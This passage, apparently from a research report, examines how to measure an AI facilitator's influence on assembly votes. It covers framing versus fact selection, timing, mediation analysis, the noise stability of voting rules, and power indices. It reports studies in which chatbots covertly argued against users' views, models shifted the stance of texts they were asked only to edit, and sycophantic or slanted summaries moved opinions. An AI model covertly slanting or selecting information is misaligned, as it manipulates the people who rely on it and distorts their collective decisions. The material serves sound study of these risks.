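This split may not mean much when channels interact. The Shapley value divides the 8-point interaction equally, but the data don't support an equal division over any other. The shares also don't predict what would happen if someone changed the brief. Putting the AI's facts into the civil servants' wording would lower the passage rate by 12 points, not 8, while having the AI only reword the civil servants' brief would raise it by 4. Framing's share of 8 points correctly predicts the effect of changing the wording only if half of the assemblies get each set of facts, as in the experiment.

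The average can also hide that framing raises passage with one set of facts and lowers it with another. If the AI's wording had lowered passage from 50 to 46 percent with the civil servants' facts, framing's share would still be positive, at (−4 + 12)/2 = 4 points.

An interaction may come from the voting rule rather than the brief. Suppose the proposal would get 47 votes in every 101-member assembly without the AI's wording or its selection of facts, and each of these adds three votes regardless of the other. Either change alone brings the proposal to 50 votes, one short of a majority, while both together bring it to 53. The passage rate is then 0 percent with neither change or only one, and 100 percent with both. The two channels therefore look entirely dependent on each other, although their effects on votes are additive. Researchers should publish all the passage rates and vote counts,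 and treat a Shapley split as a summary of them.

### Why an edit changes several things at once

The four briefs are hard to write because changing one feature of a text can change others. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) discusses experiments in which voters read descriptions of political candidates. A researcher may want to know the effect of military service, but can only randomly assign whole texts, and there are many ways to mention service or leave it out. A sentence about service might also make a candidate sound older or more conservative. Random assignment can show that one text did better than another, but not which of their differences was responsible.

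*The Confounder Trap* (2026) describes readers as responding to both the feature under study and other attributes of the same text. Isolating the feature means changing it while holding the other attributes fixed, which is difficult without a full list of them. In one newer approach, which *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) attributes to Imai and Nakamura, researchers generate the texts with a model and use its internal representation of them to estimate the effect. However, no statistical adjustment can separate vividness from length if every vivid brief is longer than every plain one.

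If an AI makes the edits, it may also change things nobody asked it to change. When Khatiwada and colleagues used language models to vary the sentiment and balance of news articles, the models dropped quotations from some articles. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* reports that several popular families of models shifted the stance of human-written texts when asked to edit them, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Asking a model to "reword this brief" could therefore change the brief's argument.

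A summary can change the framing and selection of information at the same time. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the framing in 14.5 to 16 percent of their summaries of interviews and product reviews, and one small model did so in 34.5 percent. The models also favoured content from certain parts of the source. They included GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, so the rates may not apply to current systems, but the test is worth repeating on any AI that will summarize for an assembly.

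A researcher can catch some of these changes before the experiment starts by asking people who don't know its purpose to list the facts in each brief and rate the brief's tone. If the lists differ for two briefs that should contain the same facts, the researcher rewrites or discards those briefs.

For the same reason that a study should test several models and prompts, it should use several wordings in each condition. Suppose that briefs of the same type differ in their passage rates with a standard deviation of 6 points, because one has a clumsy opening and another a memorable example. If each condition has 385 assemblies divided equally among K briefs, and the passage rates are about 50 and 60 percent, the standard error of the difference in points is

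√(3.6² + 2 × 6² / K).

| Briefs per condition | Standard error | 95 percent interval for a 10-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 points | −8 to +28 |
| 5 | 5.2 points | 0 to +20 |
| 20 | 4.0 points | +2 to +18 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few additional briefs, but adding briefs cannot remove a difference that all of them share. If the AI makes every favourable version longer, using 20 pairs will not remove the difference in length.

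### Experiments on wording and facts

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger recent experiments on subtle AI slant. In it, 1,912 Americans read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote as a historian, with a liberal slant or with a conservative slant. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

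| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 |

The default summary matters most for anyone commissioning an AI brief. It was written without any request for a slant, yet its readers ended up 0.10 points more liberal than readers of Wikipedia, about half the shift produced by the deliberately liberal version. All the summaries were factually accurate, and Shu and colleagues attribute the differences to framing. But accurate summaries can include different facts, so unless someone checks that every version contains the same ones, the differences may come partly from selection.

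*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) aimed to keep the facts constant and change only the values to which a chatbot appealed. It analysed 336 people who rated their preferred level of US defence spending on an eight-point scale before and after talking with one of three chatbots. However, the prompts told one chatbot to convince the user "persuasively" to raise the budget, another to convince the user "persuasively" to lower it, and the neutral one to avoid persuading. Both persuaders also appealed to the same value, fiscal conservatism. The experiment therefore compares opposite aims as much as different frames.

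Preferences fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that argued for cuts, fell by 0.25 with the neutral one and rose by 0.18 with the one that argued for increases. The gap of 0.63 between the two persuasive chatbots was significant, but the chatbot that argued for cuts did not differ significantly from the neutral one. Wise and colleagues also report a "backfire effect", in which people moved away from a chatbot that clashed with their politics. Of the 35 conservatives who talked with the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 ended up wanting more spending, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked with the neutral one. This difference is very little evidence that the argument itself backfired.

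Selecting which facts to present can strongly influence a decision even when every fact is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how people go wrong when they see only confirming evidence and don't allow for how it was selected. Suppose a member thinks the tram proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 70 percent of the relevant facts would favour it if it is good and 30 percent if it is bad. Five favourable facts drawn at random would justify odds of (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, that it is good. But if the AI lists only favourable facts and could have found five whether the proposal was good or bad, the list is no evidence that it is good. A member who mistakes the list for a random draw will become nearly certain that the proposal is good, and checking each fact won't reveal the error.

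*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a two-by-two experiment in which an AI search tool gave people information either for or against ranked-choice voting, where voters rank candidates. The tool's tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic, meaning flattering and agreeable. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller, independent effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both.

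An experiment compares only the particular changes its researchers chose, so a larger effect from selection than from flattery doesn't show that selection generally matters more than tone. Replacing arguments for a policy with arguments against it is about as large a change of information as anyone could make, and a milder change might have had less effect than the flattery. Researchers should therefore choose changes that a real AI might plausibly introduce. For an assembly, they could take several briefs the AI actually wrote, measure how their facts and tone vary, and use that range in the experiment.

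Other experiments vary the information by restricting what the AI may say. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, conversations of about six minutes with a chatbot moved Americans' support for presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100, and chatbots that were not allowed to use facts lost more than half their effect. This suggests that much of the effect comes from information, although a chatbot without facts presumably also sounds vaguer and writes differently. Removing a single feature can matter much less. In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people discussed a conspiracy belief with GPT-4 under eight variations of the conversation, and the AI reduced belief under most of them.

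Changing one line of a prompt can change more than one channel. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one that differs only in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Sycophancy in that study includes both agreeable language, which is framing, and a tendency to offer considerations that support the user's initial leaning, which is selection. The experiment can therefore show the effect of the prompt, but not which channel caused it.

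### Order, moment and length of exposure

A researcher can vary three aspects of timing separately: order, the moment of intervention and the length of exposure. Order varied in New Haven, where half of the groups discussed the airport first. The moment of intervention is when in the meeting the AI writes, and the length of exposure is how long or how often members hear from it.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a summary's position on the page changes its effect. In the study, 2,004 people saw mock search results on a health issue. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one at the top or in the middle that emphasized either benefits or harms. Compared with no summary, summaries about benefits moved attitudes towards their stance by 0.25 standard deviations, and those about harms by 0.27. Summaries at the top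 moved attitudes further than the same summaries in the middle, by 0.10 standard deviations for benefits and 0.17 for harms, though only the difference for harms was significant on its own. Position had no significant effect on support for policies, which is the outcome closest to a vote.

The researchers expected the top position to work through anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first thing one reads. It may also work because fewer people read a summary halfway down the page. A researcher could separate the two effects in a brief by requiring everyone to read both sides' arguments and randomizing only which comes first.

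The effect of timing is harder to study because a good facilitator chooses when to speak. The AI in the hiring experiment spoke when it scored a message as likely to help, so groups that heard from it early probably differed from groups that heard from it late. Randomizing the timing solves this problem. For example, the AI could prepare one summary of the brief and post it 10 minutes into a 60-minute meeting in a randomly chosen half of the groups, and 50 minutes in for the rest. The summary should not refer to anything members have just said, because the late version would then have different content.

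Even then, members who get a late summary have talked for longer before it, and have less time to respond to it, than members who get an early one. These two periods add up to the length of the meeting, so a researcher can't change one without changing the other or the length of the meeting. If late summaries have a larger effect, researchers could help explain why by adding a group of assemblies that meet for 100 minutes and get the summary after 50. Their members would talk for as long before the summary as those in the late condition, and have as long to respond to it as those in the early condition.

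One openly persuasive conversation with an AI can change attitudes much more than eight weeks of covert persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally over eight weeks. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

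Besides length, the conditions differed in how openly the chatbot argued and how much people talked about the policy, so this result doesn't show that exposure becomes less persuasive as it gets longer. Someone who never brought up economics might have seen few or none of the covert arguments. To isolate the effect of length, researchers could give everyone the same openly persuasive chatbot, randomly assign them to one, three or eight sessions, and end all the schedules on the same day.

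The measured effect also depends on the delay before the final survey. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the 21 points faded at that rate, about 8 or 9 would be left. The same study found that conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average, were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model. That difference could come from the conversation's greater length or from its responses to what people say.

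Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk from chatbots, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This is reasonable for private use but less reassuring for an assembly, where members are there to discuss the proposal and can't easily avoid the facilitator. A facilitator with a covert slant would have their attention on the proposal for the whole meeting, so neither 1 point nor 21 points is a good estimate of its effect.

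### Channels that researchers cannot set

A researcher can control the AI's messages but not what members say in response. An AI facilitator that improves a group's choice may do so by getting members to share more facts, or in another way, such as helping them reach agreement. Mediation analysis tries to separate the part of the effect that occurs through a measured variable, called the mediator, from the rest.

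Let M be whether the group shares its key facts, with M(*a*) its value under the AI and M(*b*) its value under the baseline. D(*a*, M(*b*)) is the decision a group would reach with the AI present but with only as much sharing as it would have had under the baseline. If Pr is the share of groups choosing the best option, then

Natural indirect effect = Pr[D(*a*, M(*a*))] − Pr[D(*a*, M(*b*))]

Natural direct effect = Pr[D(*a*, M(*b*))] − Pr[D(*b*, M(*b*))].

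The indirect effect is the part that comes through sharing, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. "Natural" means only that the mediator takes the value it would have had by itself under the stated condition.

D(*a*, M(*b*)) is the decision a group would make with the AI if its members shared the facts they would have shared without it. No experiment can observe this outcome directly, because no group can be in both conditions at once. Estimating its average requires that groups that share facts and groups that don't are otherwise comparable, after adjusting for what was measured beforehand. Randomly assigning the AI doesn't make them comparable. The usual method also requires that the AI doesn't change anything else that affects both sharing and the decision. An AI facilitator could easily violate this assumption by making members feel more at ease, which might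 lead them to share more and agree more readily.

An invented example shows how badly this can go wrong. Half of all groups are motivated and choose the best option 60 percent of the time. The other half are unmotivated and do so 20 percent of the time. Neither the AI nor sharing facts changes these rates. Motivated groups always share their facts. Unmotivated groups never do so without the AI, but the AI gets half of them to share.

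| | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that shared the facts | 30 of 50 chose best (60%) | 35 of 75 chose best (47%) |
| Groups that did not | 10 of 50 chose best (20%) | 5 of 25 chose best (20%) |
| All groups | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The AI added unmotivated groups to the row of groups that shared their facts, so a researcher who compares only the groups in that row will wrongly think that the AI lowered success by 13 points. A standard mediation analysis is also misleading. It multiplies the 25-point rise in sharing by the 26.7-point gap between the groups in the AI column that shared and those that didn't, which gives an indirect effect of +6.7 points. Because the total effect is zero, the direct effect must be −6.7 points. The researcher would then wrongly conclude both that the AI helped groups by encouraging people to share and that it harmed them in some other way.

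Real transcripts have the same ambiguity. In Alsobay's city experiment, mentioning facts in favour of Myloria, the misleading option, was more strongly associated with choosing it than mentioning facts in favour of another city was with choosing that city. Members may have given the facts about Myloria too much weight, or groups that already leaned towards Myloria may have spent more time on its merits. Adjusting for the number of facts mentioned can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers who use mediation analysis should at least report how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to produce their result.

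A better option is for researchers to control the mediator themselves. In a hidden-profile task, they could give every member all the facts in a randomly chosen half of the groups, then randomly assign the AI to half of the groups in each condition. If the AI improves choices by 24 points when the facts are divided among members but by only 2 when every member has them all, it probably helps mainly by getting members to pool their facts. If it still improves choices by 20 points in the fully informed groups, it mainly helps in other ways. This factorial design measures the AI's effect at two fixed levels of information, without assuming anything about why some groups talk more than others.

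## How small shifts of opinion change collective outcomes

Suppose a trial finds that an AI facilitator raises support for the tram proposal by 1 percentage point, about as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion did in the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. Whether that changes the decision depends on how close the vote would have been. It also depends on whether the AI moves people in the same direction, so that the changes add up, or independently and at random, so that they largely cancel out.

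If 10,001 voters each vote yes or no with equal probability, independently of one another, the margin between the two sides is typically about 100 votes. If a random 1 percent of them switch their votes, roughly half of the 100 or so switches go each way, so the margin typically moves by only about 20 votes, and the result flips 6.4 percent of the time. If the same number of voters all switch from no to yes, the margin moves by 200 votes, and the chance of a yes result rises from 50 to about 98 percent. With 101 voters, it rises only to about 58 percent, because 1 percent is about one voter, whose switch moves the margin by two votes when the typical margin is about ten.

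### Random changes

Noise sensitivity is how likely a voting rule's outcome is to flip when a small share of votes changes at random. Mathematicians usually explain it with counting errors. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, gives the example of a machine that records the opposite of each vote with probability 0.01. If voters are evenly divided and numerous, and the majority wins, then

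Pr[outcome flips] = arccos(1 − 2*e*) / π,

where *e* is the share of votes that flip and arccos is the inverse cosine in radians.

The formula comes from counting each yes as +1 and each no as −1, so that the sign of the total gives the winner. The totals before and after the errors behave like two normally distributed variables. Their correlation is 1 − 2*e*, because a vote matches its recorded version with probability 1 − *e* and differs from it with probability *e*. Two such variables with correlation *r* have opposite signs with probability arccos(*r*)/π. When *e* is 1 percent, this is arccos(0.98)/π, or 6.4 percent. The formula is exact only in the limit of a very large electorate, but it is close for 101 voters, where the true figure is 5.4 percent.

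When the error rate *e* is small, the probability of a wrong result is close to 0.64√*e*, so cutting *e* to a quarter of its value only halves that probability.

When decisions flip at random, as many change from defeat to victory as the reverse, so the passage rate stays the same. The flip probability, Pr[D(*a*) ≠ D(*b*)], includes these flips because it counts changes in both directions.

### Votes in districts

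Many organizations hold local votes and then follow the majority of districts. This two-tier rule is more fragile. If there are many equal districts and 1 percent of votes flip at random, each district's result flips with probability 6.4 percent. The flipped districts then act as random errors in the vote among districts, so the same formula applies again:

arccos(1 − 2 × 0.064) / π ≈ 0.16.

The overall result flips about 16 percent of the time. Mossel points out that the probability of a flip now grows with the fourth root of the error rate instead of the square root, so halving that probability requires cutting the error rate to a sixteenth of its value.

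The American Electoral College is roughly a two-tier rule with districts of different sizes. *Designing Stable Elections* (Heilman, 2021) reports that random errors are more than four times as likely to change its result as that of a national majority vote. For 51 equal districts, Heilman calculates a ratio of 5.7, but only when errors are so rare that two districts seldom flip at once. At an error rate of 1 percent, the ratio is about 2.5. In the 2000 election, changing 269 votes in Florida would have reversed the result, although the national margin was about 500,000 votes.

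Those 269 votes would all have had to change in the same direction and in the right state. An AI that persuaded people only in marginal districts could therefore change a result with a tiny effect on national opinion. An equal push everywhere can have slightly less effect with districts than under a single majority vote. If 9,999 evenly divided voters are split into 99 districts of 101 voters each, a 1-point push toward yes raises the chance of a yes to about 95 percent, compared with 98 percent under a single majority vote.

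### Why majority is the stablest rule

No reasonable rule for choosing between two options resists random errors much better than majority voting. This is the "majority is stablest" theorem, which Elchanan Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved in 2005. It assumes that voters choose independently and are equally likely to favour either option, that each vote is independently changed by an error with the same probability *e*, below one half, and that the rule gives both options an equal chance of winning. It also assumes that each voter has only a small influence, meaning a small probability of being able to change the result alone. Under these conditions, the probability that errors flip the result is at least arccos(1 − 2*e*)/π minus a small amount, which shrinks to zero as the largest individual influence does.

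The theorem would be false without the last two conditions. If a rule always declares "yes", the outcome never flips, but "no" has no chance of winning. Under a dictatorship, the outcome flips only when an error hits the dictator's vote, which happens 1 percent of the time instead of 6.4 percent.

Giving some members extra votes can have a similar but milder effect. *When Majority Fails* (2026) discusses a 1999 conjecture that plain majority is the least stable of all weighted majorities. The conjecture is false for every odd number of voters from five up, but it doesn't conflict with the theorem, because weights can give a few people a large influence. Giving a board's chair many extra votes may better protect the board against random mistakes, but it also means an AI gains more by persuading the chair.

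Among balanced rules, majority voting also protects best against an adversary who sees the votes and chooses which to change. Heilman shows that no other balanced rule has fewer combinations of votes that such an adversary can overturn. The protection is still weak. If 10,001 voters each chose between two options by a fair coin flip, an adversary who could change any 100 votes could reverse the result about 95 percent of the time.

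A voting rule that is stable against random errors can still be sensitive to a push that moves all voters in the same direction. For a small push, the change in the passage rate is approximately the push multiplied by the total influence, the sum of all voters' individual influences. For 101 evenly divided voters under majority rule, the total influence is about 8, so a push of 1 percentage point raises the passage rate by about 8 points. Kalai (2018), in *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games*, notes that majority rule has the largest total influence of any two-option voting rule in which an extra yes vote can't hurt yes. In this model, majority rule therefore responds most strongly to a small push in one direction, even though it also best resists random errors.

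### Real margins are less predictable

The rise from 50 to 98 percent assumes that voters are independent and evenly divided, which Kalai acknowledges is far from realistic. If votes were independent coin flips, large elections would almost always be extremely close, and a tiny shift in opinion would decide them. Real voters hear the same news and react to the same events, so their votes move together in ways nobody can fully predict.

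The 2024 American presidential election illustrates the difference. If its more than 150 million voters had chosen independently, the vote share would have had a standard deviation of about 0.004 percentage points. Yet polls put the candidates within a point of each other in six critical states, and the forecaster Nate Silver gave each candidate an even chance, as *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) recounts. The post defends this uncertainty and attributes polls' imperfections to nonsampling error, which doesn't disappear when pollsters interview more people.

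A similar gap appears in estimates of the chance that a single vote decides a presidential election. Under the coin-flip model, Heilman puts it at around 1 in 10,000 for a majority vote among 100 million people. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) uses forecasts based on polls to estimate an average of 1 in 60 million for the 2008 election. The Electoral College explains little of the difference, because the coin-flip model gives a similar figure for a two-tier vote.

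A better conversion starts with a forecast of the vote without the AI. Let *m* be the expected yes share, *s* the standard deviation of the actual share around it, *T* the share needed to pass and *d* the AI's push towards yes, all in percentage points. If the share is approximately normal, then

Pr[the push changes the result] = Φ((*m* + *d* − *T*)/*s*) − Φ((*m* − *T*)/*s*),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is the probability that the yes share would have fallen short by no more than *d*. With *m* and *T* at 50, *s* at 3 and *d* at 1, it is Φ(0.33) − Φ(0) ≈ 0.13. The push changes the winner about 13 percent of the time, whatever the electorate's size.

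Group size matters only if it changes *s*, the total standard deviation of the vote share. In an assembly of 101 people, chance differences between members add a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Combining this with 3 points of shared uncertainty gives *s* = √(3² + 5²) ≈ 5.8 points, so a push of 1 point changes about 7 percent of results.

For each case, the table compares a model in which 1 percent of voters change their votes at random with one in which a 1-point push moves voters from no to yes.

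| Voters | Random changes, independent voters | Common push, independent voters | Random changes, shared uncertainty of 3 points | Common push, shared uncertainty of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 5% | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| 10,001 | 6% | 48% | 1% | 13% |
| 1,000,001 | 6% | 50% | 0.1% | 13% |

Shared uncertainty makes extremely close results rare in a large electorate, so random changes to individual votes rarely alter the outcome. A shift in the same direction across voters still matters, because its effect on the margin grows in proportion to the number of voters.

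The probability also depends on which side is ahead. The next table gives the probability that a 1-point push towards yes changes the result when the standard deviation is 3 points.

| Expected yes share, relative to the share needed | Chance that the push changes the result |
|---|---|
| 10 points below | 0.1% |
| 5 points below | 4.3% |
| 2 points below | 11.7% |
| Equal | 13.1% |
| 2 points above | 9.4% |
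| 5 points above | 2.5% |
| 10 points above | 0.03% |

An AI that changes hardly any results on lopsided questions might change one result in eight on a close question. A company that tested its AI only on lopsided questions could therefore truthfully report that the AI changes hardly any results.

### Errors in the signals people vote on

An AI adviser affects the information people use to decide, whereas counting errors occur after they have decided. *Thoughts on Noise and Quantum Computation* (Kalai, 2018) uses a model of elections to show how much this difference can matter. Voters live in communities, and each receives an independent signal favouring one candidate. They also see their neighbours' signals, and if one candidate has a decisive lead in the community, the other candidate's supporters switch. In large electorates of this kind, the outcome almost always stays the same even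 if 40 percent of votes are miscounted at random, but small random errors in the original signals can easily change it.

In a simpler version, there are 101 communities of 10,001 voters, and everyone votes for whichever option most signals in their community favour. Each community votes unanimously, so even the closest possible election has a margin of 10,001 votes. Randomly miscounting 40 percent of votes would reverse the result only about 0.3 percent of the time. But the election is in effect a two-tier majority vote on the signals, so random errors in 1 percent of the signals reverse the result about 16 percent of the time, and even a perfect recount of the votes would not reveal the errors.

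When one AI advises many voters, the errors in their signals may not be independent. Suppose one in five of 10,001 voters asks a chatbot about a proposal, and a misleading answer changes the votes of 5 percent of those who ask, or 1 percent of the electorate. The changes mostly cancel if the chatbot misleads different people in different directions, but they all favour yes if it gives everyone the same underestimate of the cost. With shared uncertainty of 3 points, the chance of changing the outcome of an evenly balanced vote is about 1 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second.

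An audit that records only the proportion of wrong answers can't distinguish between these situations. The auditor also needs to check which answer the errors favor, for example by asking the same question in many wordings and from many accounts. Dividing voters evenly among four AI systems would halve the typical common push if the systems' biases were independent and of similar size. But the six models in the deliberative poll comparison had similar effects on opinion for nearly every topic, so the benefit might be much smaller in practice.

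Accurate advice can also greatly improve a group's decision, even if it improves each voter's judgment only slightly. The mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter independently has a better than even chance of recognizing the better option, a majority becomes more likely to choose it as the number of voters grows. If an AI raised this chance from 50 to 51 percent for each of 10,001 voters, the majority would have a 98 percent chance of choosing correctly. If it instead lowered each voter's chance to 49 percent, the majority's chance would fall to 2 percent.

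### Supermajorities

How easily a small shift in support changes a vote's result depends on how far expected support is from the threshold, so requiring a supermajority doesn't necessarily make a decision harder to influence. Suppose expected support is 52 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A push of 1 point towards yes changes the result of a majority vote 9.4 percent of the time, but only 0.6 percent of the time if the proposal needs 60 percent. If expected support is 60 percent instead, the supermajority vote is easier to change than the majority vote, and the same push changes its result 13 percent of the time.

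Small shifts of opinion can have the largest effect when a decision must be unanimous. If each of 12 committee members independently votes yes with probability 0.95, all 12 vote yes 54 percent of the time. Increasing each member's probability to 0.96 raises this to 61 percent, but makes almost no difference under majority rule.

According to a version of the stability theorem in Heilman's survey, among voting rules that have the same chance of passing a proposal and give each voter little influence, a simple vote threshold is the most stable against random errors. The chance of passing must be held fixed because a rule that almost never passes anything is trivially stable.

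### Votes with several options

With three or more options, the voting method matters more. In *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, Heilman (2022) simulated elections with randomly ranked ballots, then replaced a small share of the ballots with new random ones. The table gives the estimated probability that the winner changed when 1 percent of the ballots were replaced.

| Method | Three options | Four options |
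|---|---|---|
| Plurality: most first choices wins | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Borda: points for each rank | 6.6% | 8.4% |
| Instant runoff: eliminate the last-placed option and transfer its votes | 7.8% | 10.3% |
| Copeland: most head-to-head wins | 11.7% | 15.9% |

For comparison, the figure for a majority vote between two options was 4.5 percent. This is lower than the 6.4 percent above because a random replacement matches the original vote half the time, so only 0.5 percent of votes change. Heilman suggests that complicated methods are more fragile because they depend on more conditions, and an error can upset any of them. Ties may also contribute to Copeland's poor performance. In about 8.8 percent of large random elections with three options, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so each option has one win and all three tie.

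Mathematicians have long conjectured that plurality is the most stable voting method when voters name a single option and all options have an equal chance of winning. Heilman (2026), in *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT*, proved this for three options when at least 60 percent of the votes are replaced with random ones. No real count would have nearly that much noise. Heilman's survey also reports an earlier proof for sufficiently small error rates.

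Coordinated changes can alter the winner under all the common voting methods. In *The Impact of a Coalition*, Xia (2023) proved that for many of them, including Borda and instant runoff, the chance that some coalition of *B* voters out of *n* could change the winner grows in proportion to *B*/√*n*, up to a ceiling. A hundred coordinated voters among 10,000 therefore matter about as much as a thousand among a million.

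Persuading people to support one option can also cause another to win. Suppose a plurality vote would give A 40 percent, B 39 percent and C 21 percent. If an AI praises C and moves 2 points from A to C, B wins by 39 to 38. A researcher who recorded only C's result would see a small rise in its support and miss the change of winner. To measure the AI's effect on the decision, researchers need to compare every option's chance of winning with its chance under the baseline.

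### Budgets

An average has no threshold, so a shift shared by every member changes the result by the same amount. If an AI lowers the share that every member gives to parks by 1 point, the average falls by 1 point. Independent changes still mostly cancel out in a large group. If the AI changes each of 101 members' shares at random with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average typically moves by only about 1 point. In a group of three, it typically moves by nearly 6, so random influence on individuals can change a small group's result considerably.

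A flip probability is not much use for this kind of decision, because almost any influence changes the average slightly. The researcher should report the amount of money moved, as in the charity experiment. Some budgets have thresholds, though. If a city funds only projects that receive at least 10 percent on average, a very small shift in opinion could determine whether a project expected to get 9.8 percent is funded at all.

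### Reporting a flip probability

Estimating how much an AI changed a group's decision requires measuring its effect on votes under real meeting conditions, including any influence members pass on to one another. A change on a seven-point opinion scale isn't enough, because someone can move from strong to mild support without changing their vote.

A researcher with data from many baseline assemblies can avoid assuming a normal distribution. Suppose 200 assemblies of 101 people vote without the AI, and 14 of them reject the proposal with exactly 50 yes votes. An AI that adds one yes vote in every assembly would have changed those 14 results, or 7 percent of the total. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 3.5 to 10.5 percent, before allowing for uncertainty about how many votes the AI adds.

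For a single large vote, the researcher needs a forecast instead. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) argues that forecasting models can give useful estimates even for events too rare to have happened yet. The weak point is the forecast's standard deviation. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) describes how hard it is to check whether forecasters have stated their uncertainty correctly, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with several plausible standard deviations.

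Suppose a study estimates that an AI raises support by 1 percentage point (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 1.8), and that expected support without it is 51 percent. The table gives the chance that the AI changes a majority vote from no to yes.

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Push of 0.2 points | Push of 1 point | Push of 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3% | 15% | 23% |
| 3 points | 2% | 12% | 19% |
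| 5 points | 2% | 8% | 13% |

The researcher could report a flip probability of about 12 percent, with a plausible range of 2 to 23 percent. The researcher chose the standard deviations, so this range is not a 95 percent confidence interval. If the interval for the push had included zero, the researcher would also have to account for changes from yes to no.

These figures assume that the AI shifts support by the same amount in every vote. If the shift varies, the AI can change many decisions even if its average effect is zero. Suppose that support without the AI averages 50 percent across assemblies, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the AI shifts support in each assembly by an independent amount with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. The correlation between support with and without the AI is then 1/√2, so the AI changes arccos(1/√2)/π, or 25 percent, of the results,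 but the passage rate stays at 50 percent.

An experiment that compares passage rates can only set limits on the flip probability. If the passage rate is 50 percent without the AI and 60 percent with it, the AI changed at least 10 percent of results and at most 90 percent. The minimum applies if every change was from no to yes. A researcher who reports a single figure between these limits has to assume something about how the push varies, and should state that assumption.

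The report should give both the shift in support and the flip probability, because readers draw different conclusions from the two. *Projecting Confidence* (2021) found that people judge a race's competitiveness differently when they see a candidate's chance of winning instead of an expected vote share. The difference is partly mathematical, since a lead of one standard error, which most researchers would call statistically indistinguishable from a tie, corresponds to an 84 percent chance of winning (*So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, 2020). Better graphics may not prevent confusion. In an experiment described in *Is there a middle ground in communicating uncertainty in election forecasts* (2020), many people seemed to guess a probability from the difference between two averages, even when an animation showed them the probability fairly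 directly.

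## Assigning the AI a share of a group decision

Suppose an 11-member committee approves a proposal by 7 votes to 4, and one of the seven voted yes only because an AI adviser persuaded her. A flip probability measures how often such advice would change a result, but it doesn't divide this decision between the AI and the people who voted. Political scientists and computer scientists have several formulas that do. For this vote, they give the AI a share of zero, about a tenth or a half, depending on the formula. The shares differ so much mainly because the formulas measure different things.

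### Voting power

Power indices measure how much say a voting rule gives each member. The two best-known indices count how often a member is pivotal, meaning that changing that member's vote would change the result.

Suppose shareholders A, B, C and D hold 50, 25, 15 and 10 percent of the votes, and a proposal needs 75 percent. It passes if A and B support it, or if A, C and D do. For each shareholder, the other three can vote in eight ways. A is pivotal in five of these, when B votes yes or both C and D do. B is pivotal in three, when A votes yes and at least one of C and D votes no. C is pivotal only when A and D vote yes and B votes no, and D only when A and C vote yes and B votes no.

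The Banzhaf index assumes that all eight combinations of the other shareholders' votes are equally likely. Each shareholder's share is their chance of being pivotal divided by the total of all four chances. The Shapley–Shubik index assumes that the shareholders declare their support one at a time in random order, and counts how often each shareholder's support gives the proposal enough votes to pass. Of the 24 possible orders, that shareholder is A in 14, B in six, and C and D in two each.

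| Shareholder | Votes | Chance of being pivotal | Banzhaf share | Shapley–Shubik share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5/8 | 50% | 58% |
| B | 25% | 3/8 | 30% | 25% |
| C | 15% | 1/8 | 10% | 8% |
| D | 10% | 1/8 | 10% | 8% |

C has 50 percent more votes than D but no more power. *The power of the largest player* (2018) gives the same shares for an equivalent committee. Two other indices in the paper give that committee's largest member 40 percent and 100 percent, respectively.

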